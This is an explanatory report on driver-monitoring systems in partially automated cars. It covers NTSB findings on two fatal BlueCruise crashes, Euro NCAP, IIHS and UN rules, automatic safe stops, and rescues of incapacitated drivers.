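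The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the touchscreen. The monitoring system had issued a message and a chime 29 seconds before the crash, and again 8 seconds before it. The NTSB recovered a record of where the driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Driver looked at | Length of look |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
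| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, but the software classed the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because a 0.2-second look at the windscreen was enough to reset its timer. The timer never got past 1.6 in those five seconds. The driver could have continued like this for an hour without an alert.

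In 0.2 seconds, a driver can see that there is a road, but can seldom work out that a pair of lights ahead isn't moving. In an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

Each of the three looks at the touchscreen lasted less than two seconds, the longest glance that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend. The sequence of looks was dangerous, but a timer that restarts after every glance cannot measure it.

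A limit shorter than five seconds might not have helped. The second alert came when the Honda was still about 270 metres away and in plain view. The driver must have looked up in response, because the alerts did not continue into the last five seconds, but then went back to the map. Two weeks later, the driver told Ford that they had "definitely" paid attention to the road. The driver may have believed this, since people who keep glancing up can easily feel that they are watching.

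The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because they were distracted, likely by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Ford's 65 mph rule applied at that speed. The Honda's position was another contributing factor. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas drink-driving limit, which may be why the Honda had stopped there.

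### Philadelphia: an object in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 am on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra without braking and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing on the road and the other was getting out of a car.

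The Ford driver received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash, and looked back at the road within three seconds. For the last five seconds before the crash, the software recorded a steady gaze at the windscreen and classed the driver as attentive with high confidence. But the one picture the camera saved, from two seconds before impact, shows the driver facing forward with both eyes open and holding a dark, rectangular object that resembles a phone.

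Phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity, so they tested whether the monitoring system would have noticed phone use. In November 2024, they put a driver of similar height in a parked Mach-E, matched the position in the picture and displayed the software's output. When this driver looked at a phone in the line of sight to the road, the software recorded a gaze at the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways. With no phone, it correctly classed a look at the top of the steering wheel as a look at the instruments.

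The software correctly identified the direction of the driver's gaze, but direction alone was not enough to tell whether the driver was looking at the phone or the road beyond it, because both were in the same line of sight. The camera could not show the obstruction either, because it points up at the driver's face from the steering column and the phone was mostly outside the picture.

In principle, software could detect whether a driver is looking at something near or far, because eyes turn inwards to focus on close objects. For a phone half a metre away, each eye turns by about 3.6 degrees. That is less than the camera's maximum error of 4.1 degrees, so this camera could not reliably detect the turn. A second camera near the rear-view mirror, with a view of the driver's hands, would be a simpler solution.

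The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the Pennsylvania limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. It gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from a phone, and alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis. It attributed the distraction to the driver's over-reliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it.

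Speed contributed to the crash. A driver could see the Elantra's position from about 160 metres away. To stop in time from that point by braking hard on a dry road, a driver must start braking within 2.8 seconds at 71 mph, or 6.5 seconds at 45 mph. Another car swerved around the Elantra just beforehand and may have hidden it, which would have left the driver less time. The NTSB also faulted Ford for not integrating BlueCruise with the car's speed-limit feature, which drivers can leave off or set to allow 20 mph over the limit.

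The NTSB treats weak driver monitoring as a safety problem that the two crashes exposed, not as part of the probable cause of either. That seems right, because nobody can show that a better alert would have saved the three people who died, especially in Philadelphia, where the driver was drunk. But in both cars the software classified the driver as attentive up to the moment of impact. The NTSB has asked Ford to make its new cars issue alerts sooner, warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It wants regulators to require the same of other carmakers.

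### What Euro NCAP requires

Stricter thresholds already exist in Europe. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, which carmakers use in their advertising. Distraction and drowsiness alerts used to be worth two points in its ratings, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*, but driver monitoring has been worth 25 points since January 2026.

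Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds. A short distraction is a series of glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Phone use is a separate category. The system must monitor the driver on every journey, whether or not the automation is on.

| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP (2026) |
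|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 to 4 s |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted | Alert after 10 s away within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, according to the NTSB |
| Phone in the line of sight | Classed as looking at the road | Points for detecting it in several positions |

The two-second reset comes from the NTSB, which cites the October 2025 version of the rules. The July 2026 version requires only that the driver look back for long enough to interpret the situation fully. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has laboratories test each car against the reset time its maker declares. Carmakers therefore have some freedom to choose the reset time, although 0.2 seconds would be hard to reconcile with the July 2026 wording.

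In the San Antonio crash, the three-second rule would have brought the second alert forward by about two seconds, to roughly 10 seconds before impact. The ten-second rule is harder to apply. The driver looked away for at least nine of the last 13 seconds, made up of at least five seconds before the actual second alert and four of the last five seconds before impact. There is no detailed record of the three seconds in between. If the driver looked at the road for two of them without a break, the count would have restarted and no warning would have followed. If not, the count would have been near its limit at impact. Even then, the warning could easily have come too late, because the driver had to brake hard at least 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time.

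Euro NCAP also accepts other ways of counting. Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, researchers at a Swedish transport institute, developed one that treats attention as a tank holding two seconds. The tank drains while the driver looks away and, after a delay of a tenth of a second, refills at the same rate when the driver looks back. If the San Antonio driver had started the last five seconds with a full tank, the first look at the touchscreen would have left 0.6 seconds in it, and the glance at the road would have raised that to 0.9. The tank would have emptied during the second look at the touchscreen, 2.3 seconds before impact. That is just too late to stop, but early enough to brake and hit the Honda at a much lower speed.

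Euro NCAP also requires carmakers to show that the camera works for drivers from their teens to the age of 80, with all skin tones, with face masks or long beards, and in both bright daylight and near-darkness. Very dark sunglasses may stop it from working, but the car must then alert the driver to this within ten seconds. Carmakers provide most of the evidence, and laboratories check a sample on a test track.

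### The IIHS safeguard ratings

On 12 March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. It tested 14 systems and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Teammate, on the Lexus LS, was acceptable, and systems from General Motors and Nissan were marginal. Both Ford systems, including BlueCruise, and both Tesla systems were poor.

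The ratings cover more than monitoring. For example, IIHS wants the automation to be unavailable if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off automatic emergency braking. Ford, however, lets drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on.

Ford did well on driver monitoring. IIHS looks for two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. Before 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind or start to slow down. Both Ford systems met these requirements. Seven of the other systems did not give two kinds of alert even within 15 seconds. Ford's cars also reacted at once when testers covered the camera.

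Ford's system did well on reminders in the IIHS tests but stayed silent in San Antonio. The IIHS test driver looked away and kept looking away, which Ford's timer handles properly. No test involved repeated short glances. IIHS did test something closer to the Philadelphia problem. Its engineers held a phone-sized foam block, and the Ford systems failed to detect that the driver's hands were full.

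The results apply to the software of early 2024, and several carmakers have changed theirs since. The Teslas that IIHS tested, for instance, did not yet have the update from the December 2023 recall. The NTSB points out that Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, has rated some of the same vehicles differently from IIHS. Drivers can also deliberately trick monitoring systems, and IIHS tests for this too.

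### How many alerts will drivers put up with?

Carmakers could keep shortening the limits and lengthening the resets if this catches more inattention. The usual objection is that drivers will find the alerts annoying, then ignore them or switch the system off.

Strict alerts might be less frequent than this suggests. Seeing Machines, which sells monitoring systems, applied Euro NCAP's definitions to everyday driving in *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026). Long distractions occurred once every 1.1 hours and short ones once every 4.8 hours. At those rates, someone who commutes 50 minutes a day, five days a week, would get about five alerts a week. Drivers look away more when the automation is on, so a Level 2 driver would probably get more. By comparison, the Tesla drivers in Mueller's trial got a reminder to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes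 at motorway speed.

These figures exclude false alarms, which a lenient reset helps to limit. Suppose that the camera checks the driver's gaze five times a second and that, while the driver is watching the road, 5% of readings wrongly show them looking elsewhere, perhaps because of reflections on their glasses. A two-second look produces ten readings. If the errors are independent, all ten are correct only 60% of the time, so a strict two-second rule would ignore four in ten such looks. With Ford's rule, one correct reading is enough. Software can avoid this problem by ignoring a single stray reading, but a carmaker can't just require a longer look without improving the camera or the filtering.

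Good drivers also need to look away from the road at times, for example to check the mirrors before changing lanes. A chime at that moment would discourage this, so Euro NCAP gives no points for warnings triggered by looking at the mirrors or the instrument panel.

It instead rewards cars that make their collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive while the driver is looking away, so that they act at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 50 mph, a car covers 4.5 metres in that time. If a car that brakes 0.2 seconds earlier stops just short of an obstacle, one that brakes at the normal time would hit it at about 18 mph. A car with this feature may stop issuing distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. The driver hears fewer chimes and still gets some protection, but only from obstacles that the car can detect, which probably rules out the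 stationary cars in the two BlueCruise crashes.

Euro NCAP also sends a test driver onto public roads to note irrelevant warnings, and it can withhold points from a feature that causes serious acceptance problems. This gives carmakers a reason to avoid false alarms as well as missed distractions. It is better than letting each company set its own threshold, because a company that is alone in making its alerts stricter risks losing customers to a more permissive rival.

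Alerts still have a limited effect. Drivers in Mueller's study learned when to expect them, and some in Victor's study hit an obstacle they were looking at. An alert can make drivers look at the road, but they have to notice for themselves when the car has missed something.

### Hands-free or hands-on?

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) accepts hands that are on the wheel or ready to grab it, so IIHS does not oppose hands-free driving as such. All three systems that IIHS rated above poor allow hands-free driving. This may be partly because carmakers that let drivers take their hands off the wheel have to check on them in some other way, and a camera measures visual attention far more directly than a torque sensor.

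The argument against hands-free driving is that drivers may use their free hands for something else. A driver who must hold the wheel can still pick up a phone with one hand, but can't easily type with two. Hands-free driving may also make people more likely to treat the car as self-driving. In an IIHS survey of owners that the NTSB cites, the share who felt comfortable doing so ranged from 12% for Nissan's hands-on ProPILOT Assist to 52% for General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise. Differences in marketing and system quality could account for some of that gap.

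Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel is not enough by itself, and it made no clear difference to crashes in Victor's experiments. Whether drivers do some of the steering seems to matter more. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) that found drivers more engaged when they shared the steering with the car, partly because the car then followed the lane less precisely and they could feel its imperfections. In the IIHS tests, by contrast, Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched off lane centring as soon as the driver steered, which gives drivers a reason not to steer.

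BlueCruise allows shared steering but doesn't require it in hands-free mode. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting both forearms on it.

The most promising design for current Level 2 cars is therefore a camera with strict rules for resetting its timer, combined with steering that the driver has to share with the car. The camera can detect a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a map, and shared steering gives the driver a reason to stay involved between alerts. Ford's hands-required mode already checks both gaze and steering torque, but it works at up to 113 mph on almost any road with lane markings. The NTSB calls that speed clearly excessive because the car's emergency braking can't handle anything close to it if the driver misses a hazard.

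## When the driver is incapacitated and someone else must act

Alerts help only if the driver can respond to them. A driver who is reading a message will usually look up at a chime, but a driver incapacitated by sleep, illness, unconsciousness or severe intoxication cannot supervise the car or take over. The car then has to stop by itself, or somebody else has to step in.

| Driver's state | What an alert can do | What the car may fail to notice |
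|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Usually brings the driver's eyes back within seconds | Repeated short glances away |
| Sleep | Often wakes the driver, who may be groggy | Closed eyes behind sunglasses |
| Severe intoxication | May bring the eyes back, but not judgement or coordination | A drunk driver who looks straight ahead |
| Sudden illness | Little if the driver is confused, nothing if unconscious | A seizure with the eyes open |

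People who wake suddenly can take minutes to think clearly, so a driver who has just been woken may not be ready to drive. Drunk drivers are hard to detect because they can still respond to a chime. The drunk BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia, for example, looked back at the road soon after an alert. Some illnesses pose the same problem. People often have their eyes open during an epileptic seizure, and someone with very low blood sugar may be awake, upright and badly confused. A camera that measures only gaze could class either driver as attentive.

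An unconscious driver can also interfere with the car. UN Regulation 171 sets technical rules for Level 2 systems in Europe and many other countries. Under its original 2024 text, pressing the accelerator overrides the system's speed control, and a driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. This lets a conscious driver take over easily, but a slumping body could also override the steering by accident. An unconscious driver's foot could also press the accelerator, which is one possible explanation for the crash in Katy, Texas.

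### How often illness, sleep and drink cause crashes

Medical emergencies triggered 1.3% of the crashes that NHTSA investigated in depth between 2005 and 2007, according to the agency's 2009 analysis, which provides the best American figure. Of the drivers who fell ill, 84% had a seizure, a blackout or a diabetic reaction. Heart attacks and strokes, which feature in many rescue stories, accounted for a minority of the emergencies.

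The true share could be higher. The sample left out crashes between midnight and 6 am. After a fatal crash, doctors cannot always tell whether the driver's heart stopped before the impact or because of it, and a survivor who fears losing their licence may not mention a blackout.

Sleepiness is a much more common cause. In 2018 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, published an analysis of video from inside cars before 701 crashes. Researchers measured how much of the time the drivers' eyes were closed and judged that 8.8% to 9.5% of the crashes involved drowsiness. Police reports suggest only 1% to 2%, probably because few drivers admit to being drowsy. Alcohol is even more deadly, with about 30% of US road deaths happening in crashes involving a driver over the usual legal limit.

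These figures give a rough idea of how many medical emergencies to expect in a Level 2 fleet. Americans have about one police-reported crash per half a million miles. If 1.3% of those crashes began with a medical emergency, there would be one such crash about every 38 million miles, and Ford's billion hands-free miles would have included about 26 such emergencies. The real number could easily be half or double that, because the 1.3% comes from more serious crashes and BlueCruise drives hands-free only on highways.

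### The automatic safe stop

An automatic safe stop is a manoeuvre in which the car slows or stops by itself because the driver does not respond. A typical one goes like this:

1. The driver monitoring system detects that the driver's eyes are off the road or that their hands are off the wheel.
2. The car issues a message, then adds sounds, vibration or a short jolt of the brakes.
3. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts to slow down while it continues to steer.
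4. It switches on the hazard lights to warn the traffic behind.
5. It stops in its lane or, if it can, moves to a slower lane or the shoulder first.
6. Some cars then call for help. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, contacts an adviser at the company's OnStar service.

The car treats a driver who has had a stroke the same way as one who is asleep or ignoring the chimes. This is sensible, because in each case nobody is supervising. But if the monitoring system wrongly classes the driver as attentive at the first step, none of the later steps happen.

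Carmakers' systems differ most in where they stop the car. The European example in the next table is the version of Emergency Assist that Volkswagen introduced with the Arteon in 2017.

| | How it judges that the driver is unresponsive | What it does if alerts fail | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Camera, plus steering torque in hands-required mode | Brakes and keeps steering | In its lane, slowing to idle speed according to Ford's manuals |
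| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Cabin camera and steering torque | Sounds a continuous chime, switches on the hazard lights and stops | In its lane, or on the shoulder according to one owner |
| Volkswagen Emergency Assist | No steering, braking or accelerating by the driver | Jolts the brakes, switches on the hazard lights, weaves slightly to alert other drivers and stops | In the slow lane, if the sensors and traffic allow |

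Rishi Vohra, who owns a Tesla Cybertruck, described passing out on a freeway during a phone call after fasting for 17 hours and taking medication. According to Vohra's post on X, which the Tesla news site Teslarati reported, the truck detected this through its driver monitoring system, slowed down, turned on its hazard lights and pulled over to the shoulder, as a safe stop is supposed to do. The account is Vohra's own, though, and Vohra could not have watched the manoeuvre while unconscious. The truck's data or a police report could settle what happened, but neither is public.

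### The UN rules for an unresponsive driver

Regulation 171 requires every Level 2 system it covers to be able to make a safe stop, and it sets a deadline for each step. The next table gives these deadlines in seconds from the moment the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel, at speeds above 10 km/h. The figures in brackets apply if the car can confirm that the driver is still watching the road.

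| Latest time for | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s (10 s) |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) |
| Order to take control at once | 13 s | Not specified |
| Start of the safe stop | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. If it then slows gently, at 2 m/s², it needs another 18 seconds and about 330 metres to stop. It therefore travels almost a kilometre after the driver's eyes leave the road, with nobody watching for hazards that the system cannot detect. Carmakers may act sooner, but a car that slowed down after only five seconds would often do so for drivers who were merely looking for a junction.

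A Risk Mitigation Function performs the stop, under an older steering rule, UN Regulation 79. When the driver becomes unresponsive, the function steers the car for a limited time to bring it to a stop in a target area, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. If the Level 2 system can initiate lane changes, with or without the driver's confirmation, Regulation 171 requires the function to be able to change lanes on a highway and to head for a slower or emergency lane where possible and safe. A car with a simpler system may stop where it is.

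Governments were not enthusiastic at first. In the 2021 vote to add the function to Regulation 79, seven countries were in favour, none were against and 27 abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*. GlobalAutoRegs also records an earlier discussion in which the carmakers' representative said that existing systems could already change lanes. Britain's expert saw benefits but wanted more clarity about how reliably the car would communicate with its driver. Sweden's expert was still considering the effect on road safety.

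Regulation 171 also covers drivers who abuse the system. If a car has had to start more than one safe stop on a journey because the driver was not sufficiently engaged, it must lock the driver out of the system until they next start the car. Carmakers also need a way to check on a driver who has made no input for a long time, for instance by looking for drowsiness.

An April 2026 proposal would allow hands-free driving on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). It would also clarify the wording on the Risk Mitigation Function. Hands-free driving removes one of the two signs of an unresponsive driver, so more would depend on whether the camera can recognise a driver who is asleep in sunglasses or having a seizure with open eyes.

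GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) reports that a separate UN regulation on drowsiness warnings passed by 35 votes to none. The regulation requires a system that warns tired drivers before they fall asleep, while they can still choose to pull over. It does not require the car to stop once the driver is asleep.

Level 3 systems must meet stricter requirements. Under UN Regulation 157, excerpts of which MarkLines publishes, the system must manage all situations while it is on, and must be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond properly to a takeover request. A Level 2 system also has to stop if the driver is unresponsive, but its maker never claimed that it could detect every hazard on the way, so the stop limits the damage but doesn't guarantee safety.

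### Stopped in a live lane

When a car stops in a motorway lane, the chance of a collision grows with each vehicle that approaches. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use the lane and help takes ten minutes to arrive. A hundred vehicles will approach the stopped car in that time. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting it (an invented figure), the chance of a collision is about 2%. Moving to the shoulder before stopping removes most of this risk.

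Other partially automated cars add to the danger because of limitations like Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles. A Level 2 car could therefore complete its safe stop and be hit by another Level 2 car, with both systems working as designed. The Honda in San Antonio had stopped in its lane because of a driver rather than software, but the system in the Ford behind it would not have distinguished between the two.

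Two deaths in October 2025 illustrate the risk. At about 9:25 pm on 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped the car while trying to avoid it and pushed it into another lorry. The Tesla's 43-year-old driver died at the scene. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* used the place, time and model to match the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The report lists the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

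In the other fatal crash, just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup hit the back of a stationary Tesla Model 3 on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, found a matching report with the same speed and status. The weather was clear, and Tesla recorded nothing unusual about the road.

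Nobody has publicly explained either stop. Tesla blacked out its descriptions of the crashes, and the public part of the Florida report does not specify whether the system was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Electrek suspects phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but accepts that a medical emergency would also fit. It would also fit if the driver fell asleep and the system brought the car to a safe stop as designed. The reporting rule covers crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds before the impact, so either the cars had been stopped for less than 30 seconds or the system was still on after they stopped.

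If the car cannot reach the shoulder, it can either stop in its lane or keep driving, perhaps to the next exit or a hospital. Driving on avoids blocking the lane but extends the time the car drives without a supervisor. A few more minutes of driving may be safer than stopping in the fast lane if the system can handle almost everything on that road, but may not be if it cannot detect stationary vehicles at high speed.

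### A passenger takes the wheel

One of the best-documented rescues by a passenger involved no automation. On 26 April 2023, the driver of a school bus in Warren, Michigan, lost consciousness with more than 60 pupils on board, and the bus began to drift. A 13-year-old pupil ran to the front, took hold of the wheel and pressed the brake until the bus stopped. The school district confirmed the events and released the video from the bus.

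In a Level 2 car, a passenger would have more time to act, because the car would probably stay in its lane. But grabbing the wheel could make things worse. Some systems switch off lane centring as soon as anyone turns the wheel, so the passenger may have to steer from then on, from the passenger seat and without pedals. In many cars, pulling and holding the electronic parking brake switch brings the car to a controlled stop. A passenger who can reach the switch would do better to use it and leave the steering alone until the car has slowed, as long as the car is staying in its lane. Few passengers know this, and carmakers write their instructions for the driver.

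### A relative changes the destination

The best-known remote rescue took place early on 15 November 2025. John Brandt, 55, was driving a 2026 Tesla Model Y from Atlanta towards Birmingham, Alabama, when he had a severe heart attack. He phoned his 19-year-old son, Jack, who used the Tesla app to send the car to a hospital in Carrollton, Georgia. The hospital's heart team treated him and he survived. Tanner Health's *A Second Chance on the Highway*, the hospital's account, describes him as "barely conscious" during the call.

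The son gave more detail in Torque News, a car news site. The family phoned an uncle who lived nearby and knew the hospital. The Model Y had just passed the Carrollton exit, so it left the interstate at the next one, turned back and drove to the emergency room entrance. Doctors diagnosed a major heart attack with three arteries that needed immediate treatment.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) confirms that the system was enabled and adds that physicians thought the change of route had probably helped to save the man's life. By August 2026, the story was circulating widely alongside other American accounts of rescues by Full Self-Driving. 沈 (2026) presented a collection of these accounts to readers in Taiwan in *開車開到失去意識！特斯拉自駕神救援狂飆送醫*.

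After John Brandt's health failed, his car drove to the hospital, apparently without a mistake. His son Jack chose the destination, but the app gave him no way to brake if the car missed a red light. Unless John could still watch the road, nobody was supervising the car. The rescue also depended on the car continuing to drive. If the monitoring system had classed John as unresponsive, it should have started a safe stop, perhaps on the interstate at night. It is unclear from the public accounts why this did not happen. He may have looked ahead often enough to pass the camera's checks, or the camera may have failed to detect how ill he was.

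Below the story, however, Tesla itself advises anyone with symptoms of a heart attack to pull over, stop and call 911. Tanner Health's chief of interventional cardiology also recommends calling 911, because an ambulance crew can begin treatment on the way and alert the hospital. If John Brandt's heart had stopped on the interstate, nobody in the car could have restarted it, but an ambulance would have had to find him first. His good outcome does not prove that the same choice would be right for another patient.

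### Another motorist gets in front

In February 2017, Manfred Kick was driving a Tesla on the A9 motorway near Munich when he noticed a Volkswagen Passat drifting and scraping the crash barrier. Its driver was slumped unconscious, apparently after a stroke. Kick overtook, moved in front of the Passat and braked gently until it ran into the back of his car, then brought both cars to a stop. The Munich fire service reported the rescue.

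Kick made the decisions himself, though people sometimes tell this as a story about self-driving cars because he drove a Tesla. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Passat was steering itself. If it had been, with adaptive cruise control on, Kick might not have needed the collision, because the Passat would have slowed down behind him to keep its distance.

### The police stop of 2018 and its limits

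Police in California apparently stopped a Tesla this way the following year. At about 3:30 am on 30 November 2018, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers saw a Model S travelling at about 70 mph on Highway 101 in Redwood City. The driver seemed to be asleep and did not react to lights or a siren. One patrol car held back the traffic behind while another pulled in front of the Tesla and gradually slowed. The Tesla slowed with it and stopped, about seven miles after the officers had begun following it. They woke the driver and arrested him on suspicion of drunk driving.

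The CHP could not confirm that Autopilot was on, but thought it likely because the car, with its driver asleep, had slowed to a stop behind the patrol car. The car had also stayed in its lane for seven miles, which suggests the same. The episode lasted about six minutes, long enough for Autopilot to have issued alerts and stopped the car if it had detected that nobody was holding the wheel. One possible reason it did not stop the car earlier is that the driver's hand was resting on the wheel.

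The method works because adaptive cruise control is best at responding to a vehicle slowing down directly ahead. Police behind the car have less influence over it. In July 2020, Canadian police found a Tesla travelling at more than 140 km/h near Ponoka, Alberta, with both front seats reclined and both occupants apparently asleep. When the officer switched on the emergency lights, the vehicles ahead moved aside and the Tesla accelerated to 150 km/h into the empty lane. The police believed the car was driving itself.

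*'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that the Ontario Provincial Police stopped a Tesla Model Y in Ottawa in November 2026 and charged its driver, whose eyes had been closed and whose hands had been off the wheel. It adds that sunglasses or a piece of paper can defeat the cabin camera. *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) describes a driver who slept at the wheel on a Canadian mountain pass that summer without crashing.

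All these interventions depend on luck, because somebody has to notice the driver and have the time and space to act. Officers on patrol can carry out a rolling stop because they have a second car to control the traffic. An ordinary motorist who tries it alone takes a serious risk, and should normally keep away and call the emergency services.

### Fairfield, California: nobody could act in time

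Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers had closed several lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield at the scene of a fatal crash. A Tesla drove past their flares and cones and hit the back of a parked patrol car. Two officers standing behind the car ran clear. Two more inside it were seriously injured and spent the night in hospital. The 22-year-old driver had minor injuries. Investigators said he was not drunk, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

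The driver told officers that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. *Dashcam* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the CHP released dashcam video of the crash and hopes it will warn drivers who take chances with these systems. The video shows only what the car did, and so far the claim that the system was on rests on the driver's own statement. If he was asleep, he could know that he had switched the system on, but not whether it was still on at impact.

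The vehicle's data should show whether the partial automation was on. If it was, two protections failed: the car did not respond adequately to the flares, the cones or the patrol car, and the monitoring system did not wake the driver or stop the car beforehand. If it was off, this was a familiar kind of crash, in which a tired driver fell asleep and nothing intervened. In either case, nobody outside the car had time to help, because the officers first learned of the problem when the Tesla came through the cones.

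The 2018 rescue and the Fairfield crash both involved a sleeping driver, a Tesla and a patrol car. In the 2018 rescue, officers who knew about the problem were driving the patrol car directly ahead of the Tesla, whereas the one in Fairfield was parked in a closed lane. A Level 2 system can often follow traffic for miles without a competent supervisor, but it most needs one when it encounters an unusual scene.

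### Rescues, and drivers who should not be driving

Automation can help when a driver loses consciousness without warning. If an ordinary car is travelling at 70 mph in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, pointing one degree to the left, when its driver passes out, the car reaches the lane marking in about 1.7 seconds. A car with lane centring may follow the road for minutes, long enough for a safe stop, a call for help or the arrival of a patrol car.

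The opposite worry is that people will rely on the system when they should not be on the road. In 2016 Joshua Neally was already driving a Model X when he felt a sudden pain in his chest. He thought driving to a hospital would be quicker than waiting for an ambulance, so he let Autopilot drive for more than 20 miles to an exit near one in Branson, Missouri, and steered the last stretch himself. He had a blocked artery in the lungs, and Fortune (2016) notes that most deaths from this condition come within an hour of the first symptoms.

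The Driven's *Autonomous EV saves man* (2024) describes how MaxPaul Franklin became severely dehydrated at home, with dangerously high blood sugar, after his insulin pump failed. He managed to reach his Model Y, switched on Full Self-Driving and let it take him 13 miles to an emergency room. The headline presents this as a rescue, but the car needed an attentive driver and Franklin was too ill to drive. By his account, the system made no mistakes. If it had run a red light, he might not have been able to stop the car, and he would have exposed other people to the risk he had chosen to take.

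Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) describes a 93-year-old woman who is "now able to drive herself" to appointments and to her son's home 400 miles away. A supervising driver has to be able to take over at any moment, according to Tesla's footnote, so somebody who could not make the journey without the system is not qualified to supervise it. Age alone is not evidence of incapacity, and she may be a capable driver who finds long trips tiring.

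The balance between the two effects depends on two numbers. Let f be the share of crashes from incapacity that would still happen with the automation on, and k the factor by which automation multiplies the number of miles that people drive while incapacitated. Automation reduces these crashes if

k × f < 1.

If it prevents four out of five of them, f is 0.2, and incapacitated driving would have to become five times as common to cancel the benefit.

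For sudden illness, k is probably close to 1. A Level 2 system doesn't cause heart attacks, and cases like Franklin's must be rare compared with seizures and blackouts that strike without warning. The argument for automation is therefore strongest here. For sleep, k may be much higher, because supervising a car on an empty road is dull enough to make people drowsy, and a driver who has dozed off once without harm may worry less about doing it again. Drinkers may also drive home when they would otherwise have taken a taxi. Nobody has measured k for any of these groups.

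Videos of sleeping drivers can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the US Congress, cited a news report that had collected 43 of them when he urged NHTSA to act, according to Fadilpasic. But a driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car usually wakes or crashes within seconds, before anybody can film it. In a Level 2 car the same sleep can last for miles, which gives bystanders far more time to film. The videos prove that the monitoring systems let some people sleep, but not that sleeping at the wheel has become more common. Because the cars in them are still in lane, they also support the case for automation as much as the case against it.

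Some of the videos don't establish that the driver was asleep. FOX 9's *Is this Cybertruck driver asleep at the wheel?* (2026) describes one that a woman filmed in May in the San Francisco Bay Area. The driver doesn't noticeably move, but a passer-by can't tell whether he is asleep, ill or looking down, or whether the truck is driving itself.

### Why rescues get reported more often than failures

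Rescues are more likely to be publicised than deaths, because a surviving driver can give interviews and both the hospital and the carmaker are happy to publicise a good outcome. The carmaker also holds the data. Tesla put the Brandt story on its website with a button for booking a demonstration drive. It redacted its descriptions of the two crashes in Florida and Arizona, and local reporters did not mention driver assistance in either case until Electrek matched the records months later.

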